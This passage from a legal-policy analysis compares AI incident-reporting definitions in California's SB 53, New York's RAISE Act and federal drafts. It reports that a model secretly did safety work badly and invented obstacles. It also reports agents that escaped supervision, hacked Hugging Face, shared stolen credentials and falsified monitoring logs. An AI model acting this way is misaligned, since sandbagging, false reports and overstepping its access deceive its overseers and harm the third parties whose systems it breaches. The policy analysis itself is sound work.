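GPT-6 Astra's poor work raises the opposite difficulty. Inventing obstacles is a fairly clear example of deceiving the developer, and staff first saw it in ordinary work, not in a test designed to produce it. But safety research is not obviously a "control", because its results may make future models safer without restraining the one that did the work. This part of the definition would fit better if the model had sabotaged a monitoring program that OpenAI was about to use.

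Even that argument is harder to make for some of the assignments. One of OpenAI's examples was teaching a model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI said that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many such tasks. A model that secretly does this work badly deceives its developer, but the immediate effect is to leave another model less able to evade monitoring. This could still cause harm in the longer term, because researchers need such models to find weaknesses in their defences.

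### California's decision on Hugging Face

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was "not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Mission Local wrote in September that the law covers a limited set of incidents outside an evaluation, such as dangerous deception, physical injury and death. The newspaper came to the same conclusion about the intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's models, and about an OpenAI incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website. These were its own conclusions, not official findings.

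The state's answer is sound for the three limbs that require harm, at least on the strict reading of limb (b), but weaker for the deception limb. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their reports, which contained much of the evidence about the agents' methods. The spokesperson's statement is true of cybersecurity incidents in general but does not explain why the false logs did not count as deceiving the developer. California could still defend its position by reading "deceptive techniques" narrowly or by finding that the deception did not materially increase the risk, but it has not published reasoning on either point.

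Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack because it had several grounds for requiring a report. The text supports him, since reportable incidents included a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, and neither required an injury. The bill did require an actual increase in risk, so OpenAI might have argued that the attack only revealed an existing one. That argument would be weak, because hundreds of unsupervised agents were sharing stolen credentials for several days.

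In a July interview with KQED, Wiener called SB 53 strong and said the work was unfinished. Governor Gavin Newsom's office told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret doing so, and Khanna argued that regulation should be federal. By late August, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 before it passed, was asking California to extend it.

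Incident reports in California are confidential, so nobody outside the companies and the state can tell whether a developer has filed one, which it could have done voluntarily. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about Hugging Face, but those communications did not necessarily include an incident report. The state's yearly summaries will not name the models involved, as CalMatters noted. Ziosi writes that California still has to solve several problems, including how to get enough information about serious incidents to the government.

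### The laws behind California's lawsuit

California sued over the attack even though it had decided that the attack was not reportable. Attorney General Rob Bonta began a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He filed suit in San Francisco on 16 November.

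The complaint's title page cites two laws, and SB 53 is not one of them:

- **The Unfair Competition Law**, in section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.
- **Section 3494 of the Civil Code** allows an authorised public body or officer to act against a public nuisance, which is a harmful condition affecting a community or a considerable number of people.

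Under the first law, Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Holtzclaw, 2026) reports that the state wants civil penalties and a change in the company's practices. The state is also asking the court to make OpenAI give up profits from those practices.

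The nuisance claim depends on continuing danger to the public. An attack on one company would be a narrow basis for that claim, so the complaint describes a series of incidents, including intrusions into foreign government databases that hold health information. It argues that a future loss of control could put almost any product or service that relies on a computer at risk.

These laws avoid most of the difficulties in SB 53. Bonta does not have to prove an injury, show that a model deceived its developer, or decide whether ExploitGym was designed to elicit deception. But he does have to prove that OpenAI behaved wrongfully or created a nuisance. A reporting duty, by contrast, applies whether or not the developer was at fault, and gives the state information without a trial.

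SB 53 prohibits false or misleading statements, but the legislature narrowed that rule in September 2025. The amendments exempted good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and cut the law's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The older consumer law may therefore be a better basis for the state's claim that OpenAI gave false assurances.

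The complaint also shows how hard it can be to obtain information without an incident report. It alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to detail all the incidents it knew about. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would continue to work constructively with the Attorney General. He said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified.

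Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about the attack, which would matter for a reporting deadline. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own monitoring detected suspicious activity on 19 July, and its staff linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it became aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. If the incident had been reportable under SB 53 and OpenAI had discovered it on 20 July, the 15-day deadline would have been 4 August.

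Other states also relied on general laws. A coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In a letter quoted by City & State PA (2026), the coalition said the company might have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes. Only California had a frontier AI reporting law in force at the time.

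Four days before Bonta sued, a group of nonprofits sued five AI developers under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack, the Australian breach, and an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs can rely on all three events without showing that any was a critical safety incident.

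## Proposals to widen or replace the definition

California decided that the attack on Hugging Face was not reportable under SB 53. Most proposals made since then would add new duties alongside the four events in the law's definition rather than reword them.

### OpenAI's request to California

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to amend SB 53. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the team said the law should require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents". It described these incidents as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The company also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, so that models cannot bypass a developer's internal controls.

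Neither request would change the definition of a critical safety incident. A developer could monitor its models as the amendment required, detect one breaking into someone else's server, and have no duty to report it. SB 53 already covers some events during development, including deception of the developer, although The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes the aim as making the law reach models still in training. The larger gap in the definition is that three of its four events require harm.

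OpenAI's next statement came closer to proposing a reporting duty. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote on 9 September that developers should have to give "prompt written notice to affected parties". The duty would apply when a model, during development or evaluation, gets past another organisation's security without authorisation and "materially" accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information. Lehane said OpenAI had already advocated this in California. Hugging Face's chief executive had called on 3 August for a law forcing AI companies to disclose such hacks.

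Suppose a model from the fictional developer Norvale breaks into a Buffalo law firm's server during a programming test and copies client files. Nobody is hurt, and the model does not deceive Norvale. New York's current definition does not cover this event. Under OpenAI's September wording, Norvale would have to tell the law firm, which could then change its passwords and warn its clients. But Norvale would not have to tell the state, so officials would learn of the break-in only if someone told them.

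The wording also leaves out several events that have troubled regulators. It would not cover a person's theft of model weights, because it applies only to what a model does. It would not cover an intrusion into the developer's own network either, because the controls must belong to another organisation. An agent that a customer runs after release is outside "development or evaluation", and a developer's everyday internal use of a model might be too. Because of the word "materially", a developer could decide that a brief look at someone's files was too minor to report.

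Lehane wrote that OpenAI also supports federal reporting of "other serious AI incidents" and is still working out which ones to include. The same statement describes a model as misaligned when it pursues an objective in ways that violate human intent or established boundaries, even without malice. A definition based on that description would avoid the dispute over whether deception requires a purpose, but it could cover many trivial events.

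### The charge that the request protects incumbents

Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's changes could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. New developers would have to pay for staff, monitoring technology and review committees that OpenAI already has. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and used significant computing power. A year earlier, it had warned Governor Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that "early-stage teams often cannot".

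Kimura accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they also helped OpenAI. The objection is strongest against compulsory monitoring, which costs money even when nothing goes wrong. A wider definition of an incident would cost a company much less, since it has to write a report only when it finds a qualifying event. Lehane answers that frontier safety requirements should apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and not to startups. If California put the monitoring duty on large frontier developers only, a company of Norvale's size would escape it, although SB 53's present reporting duty covers frontier developers of any size.

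Other critics doubted OpenAI's motives more than its proposal. Nathan Calvin, who has followed the company's lobbying on SB 53, found its claim to have supported the bill "a little funny", according to The Next Web. He welcomed its acknowledgement that a model can be dangerous before release. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that some companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

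The request came in the last days of California's legislative session. On 9 September, OpenAI endorsed four other California bills that had passed the legislature, covering independent assessors, AI auditors, companion chatbots and gene synthesis. None of them deals with incident reports. Newsom's November recommendations include wider incident reporting, but he leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide what to do with them.

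### New York's RAISE Act 2.0

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced Senate Bill S10731, known as the RAISE Act 2.0, at the end of October. It would require developers to tell the state within 72 hours about significant increases in a model's risk or in the automation of AI research. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes this as an addition to the existing incident reports. Neither that article nor BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* mentions any change to the four events in section 1420(4).

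The new duty would cover what a model has become able to do, even if it hasn't done anything yet. It would bring back the danger-threshold report from the July 2025 draft of SB 53, but it would depend on the meaning of "significant" rather than on thresholds each company had set for itself.

As with "materially increased" in the current deception event, a developer needs a baseline to tell whether risk has gone up. BKReader reports that the RAISE Act 2.0 would require risk assessments every 90 days. These would partly supply a baseline, but the developer would still write the first estimate.

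Gradual change presents a different problem because no single week looks significant. If AI does 5% more of a company's research each week than the week before, the amount grows by about 89% in a quarter. The bill's quarterly reports on research automation and computing resources should show such a trend. The 72-hour duty would then be most useful for sudden jumps, such as a new model that can take over a whole stage of research.

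The argument for reporting a jump in research automation is that later dangers could arrive faster than officials expect, although the jump itself is not an "incident" in the ordinary sense and may be good news for the company and its customers. A federal bill with a similar purpose, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to track how far AI systems develop their successors by themselves, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. New York's bill would keep this information in a separate report, which has the advantage of not mixing accidents with technical progress in the yearly count of critical safety incidents.

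The bill would also change which developers are covered, applying to companies that have spent more than $1 billion over three years on developing frontier models. A company that had spent $1.2 billion but not yet sold anything would be covered, whereas under the present law its lack of revenue keeps it out of the "large" category and exempt from civil penalties. Norvale would not have to notify the state of increased risk unless its spending had passed the $1 billion threshold.

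Penalties would rise to as much as $1 million per day for a first violation and $3 million per day for later ones. The developer in the earlier example sees a one-in-twenty chance that officials will discover an unreported event. If the penalty applied to each day a report was overdue, a report 30 days overdue could cost the developer $30 million, and the expected penalty would be $1.5 million instead of $50,000. Developers would therefore risk much larger penalties by interpreting unclear wording in their own favour. They would also have an incentive to report almost everything, which could overwhelm an office as small as DIGIT.

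State-licensed examiners would check companies' safety practices and risk assessments. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only a few days and limited access to company information. Examiners with better access could find events that a developer had misclassified. This would help get information to the government, a problem that Ziosi's Carnegie study raised about California. Rewording the four events would not solve that problem if companies were still the only ones reviewing their own logs.

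Besides requiring reports, the bill would let DIGIT limit the computing power a developer uses for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk, and would let the Attorney General ask a court to halt dangerous activities. Opponents of these powers may vote against the bill even if they might accept other parts of it. In early November, the bill was before the Senate Rules Committee. It belongs to the 2025–2026 session, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass by the end of December.

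The table compares the proposals in five cases where nobody is hurt. It assumes a developer large enough for all of them to apply.

| Event | New York's current definition | OpenAI's September wording | RAISE Act 2.0's 72-hour duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| During a test, a model breaks into a law firm and copies client files | No, unless it also deceives its developer | Yes, by notice to the law firm | Probably, if the break-in reveals a greater risk than the developer had assessed |
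| An intruder copies a model's weights | No | No | Unclear, because the model itself has not changed |
| A model hides from its developer that a filter for questions about pathogens has failed | Yes, if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No | Probably |
| A new model suddenly takes over a large share of AI research | No | No | Yes, if the increase is significant |
| A nurse unplugs an infusion pump whose model has ignored an order | No | No | Doubtful, because the fault may say little about the model's overall risk |

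None of the three texts clearly covers the stolen weights. None is likely to cover the pump either, so a legislature that wanted reports of near misses would have to write a separate provision.

### Replacing the compute threshold

Some critics would first change which models the law covers. A memo from the Citizens and Technology Lab argues that compute thresholds miss AI agents and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

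An agent's behaviour depends on its training and on its operator, who decides which tools it can use, how long it runs and how many copies work together. None of these choices adds to the computation counted as training. A thousand copies of a model trained with just under 10^26 operations, with access to payment systems, could do more damage than one copy of a larger model that only answers questions. With open-weight models, the original developer cannot see what happens on other people's computers, and a firm that retrains a copy may have no duty to report.

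LawAI made a broader criticism in its comments on the draft report of California's working group. It expected compute thresholds to cover some models that pose few or manageable risks, and to miss others that could become dangerous through more efficient methods, distillation or extra computing during use. LawAI therefore urged legislators to include a way to update the threshold, and warned that they would probably leave it out unless somebody championed it. SB 53 provides for yearly recommendations on the threshold, but not on the four events.

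The alternatives also have weaknesses. OpenAI wants "capability-based" national rules, which would cover a small, efficient model if it were dangerous enough. But a developer would have to test a model before knowing whether the law applied, and a company that tested badly might wrongly conclude that it did not. A spending test like the one in the RAISE Act 2.0 is easier to check in a company's accounts, but it would miss a cheap model distilled from an expensive one. For incident reports, a legislature could avoid many of these problems by removing the threshold for the worst outcomes. Any developer whose model contributed to a death, for example, would then have to report it, whatever the model cost to train. But unless the law also limited the kinds of event that must be reported, this would produce a great many reports about ordinary software that happens to contain AI.

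### Federal bills

Congress has not passed a general reporting law for frontier AI. In August, the only enacted statute in the law firm Steptoe's tracker of selected AI legislation was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns intimate images published without consent (Steptoe, 2026). By 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared House committees, including one with incident-reporting and outside-audit requirements, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that same month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

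The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from June, is the federal proposal closest to the state definitions and uses the states' term "critical safety incident". Roll Call gives its risk threshold as harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage, the same figures as in New York. According to the Cato Institute, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would report to CAISI, which would brief Congress on the reports.

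The draft improves on the state laws in one respect, because outside auditors licensed by CAISI would check large developers twice a year. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes those audits as aimed at identifying critical safety incidents. A company that had read the definition too narrowly might then have to defend its reading to an auditor who had seen the evidence. But adopting the states' term and figures would probably carry their gaps into federal law, including the treatment of stolen weights if Congress also copied the four events.

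The main political objection is to preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. The draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter".

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three of the leading bills as of December. They would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

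| Proposal | Form | What it would add | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | House discussion draft, June 2026 | Reports of critical safety incidents to CAISI, with licensed auditors | Three-year bar on state laws targeting model development |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill H.R. 9925, since revised | A regulator, evaluations and power to block models | Stronger state laws survive |
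| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | The same, plus a licence before release | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft, new in December | A regulator, evaluations and power to block models | Stronger state laws survive |

Restrepo wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (July 2026) that H.R. 9925 could become the country's first comprehensive framework for frontier AI. An earlier version would have displaced the states' rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. If nothing in a statute ties this kind of preemption to the federal duties, a court might strike down the federal reporting requirement but leave the ban on state requirements in place, and developers would not have to report to anyone.

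### Whether New York could accept a federal definition

Even without preemption, a federal standard could replace New York's reporting rules if DIGIT accepts it as "substantially equivalent" or stricter under the substitute clause in section 1422(8) to (10). A developer that follows the federal standard must still send DIGIT the same reports at the same time, and the state can withdraw its approval, as PRIA's *Relates to transparency and safety requirements for developers of artificial intelligence models* explains.

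New York would therefore keep receiving information, but its own definition would no longer apply to developers that chose the federal route. If CAISI published guidance with suitable reporting standards, DIGIT could designate that guidance without waiting for Congress.

The Great American AI Act uses the same term and the same casualty and damage figures as New York's law. If its list of events and its deadline also matched, DIGIT could reasonably find it equivalent for large developers, but not for every developer. Norvale, with revenue of $80 million, must report to New York but would have no duty under the federal draft, so the federal rule could not sensibly replace New York's in its case. DIGIT could deal with this by accepting the federal standard only from developers that the federal draft covers.

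If the federal deadline were 30 days but the definition included every theft of model weights, the federal standard would be stricter about which events count and looser about time. New York's phrase gives no method for weighing one against the other. Officials who wanted early warning might reject the federal standard because a report after 30 days could come too late to stop an attack, or they might accept it because a late report of a theft is better than none.

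CISA's proposed rule on cyber incidents has the same 72-hour deadline but fails the test more clearly. It covers effects on the information systems of critical infrastructure operators. Those systems might be unaffected when a supervisor loses control of a crane and it breaks a worker's wrist, or when a model falsifies its developer's monitoring logs.

The Great American AI Act would also make the substitute clause largely pointless during its three-year bar, because New York probably could not enforce the reporting duty that the federal standard was meant to satisfy. The clause matters more under bills that leave state laws in force. Even under those bills, DIGIT would have no standard to designate if the federal law provided for evaluations but set no standard for incident reports.

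### One national definition or several

OpenAI (2025) argued for uniform rules in an August 2025 letter to Newsom. It warned that the roughly 1,000 bills then before state legislatures could produce a patchwork of rules that slowed innovation without improving safety. By July 2026 it was recommending what it calls reverse federalism, in which states first agree on common safeguards and Congress later makes them a national standard. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, presented the California, New York and Illinois laws as progress towards that standard.

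Because three states use nearly the same words, it is easy to underestimate how much work different definitions would create. Suppose a developer has 100 doubtful events a year and a lawyer needs a day to compare each with one definition. A single shared definition would take 100 days, while ten different ones would take 1,000, or between four and five full-time lawyers. A company with revenue above $500 million can easily afford that, but Norvale might not be able to. Different definitions would also make national totals hard to interpret, because an increase might reflect a change in one state's wording. In the text published by the New York State Senate, New York's legislature found that disclosures should be "mandatory, standardized, and objective".

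But uniformity also spreads mistakes. All three states count stolen weights only once someone is hurt, so no state is collecting the reports that would show how often such thefts happen. If New York alone required these reports, the other states could learn from the results before deciding whether to follow. In May 2025, the RAISE Act's sponsors, Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, opposed a proposed ten-year federal block on state AI laws, arguing in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* that stopping states from responding to AI's risks would "gamble with Americans' safety, civil rights, and democratic accountability".

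OpenAI now accepts part of this argument. CX Today's *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy* quotes the company as writing, "Harmonization does not mean freezing safety requirements in place." OpenAI wants lessons from real events to lead to stronger safeguards within a common framework. It disagrees with the sponsors mainly about who should act first, and whether a state that acts alone should be able to keep its stricter rule once Congress has acted.

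A federal minimum that states can add to seems better for incident reports. There are few frontier developers, and an additional report costs far less than redesigning a product for each state. Every developer could use one federal form, with a box for each extra event that a state wants reported. Officials could then compare national figures for the shared events and still learn from the extra reports, such as New York's on stolen weights. The secure channel between regulators that Narayan proposes would let other states read those reports before changing their own laws.
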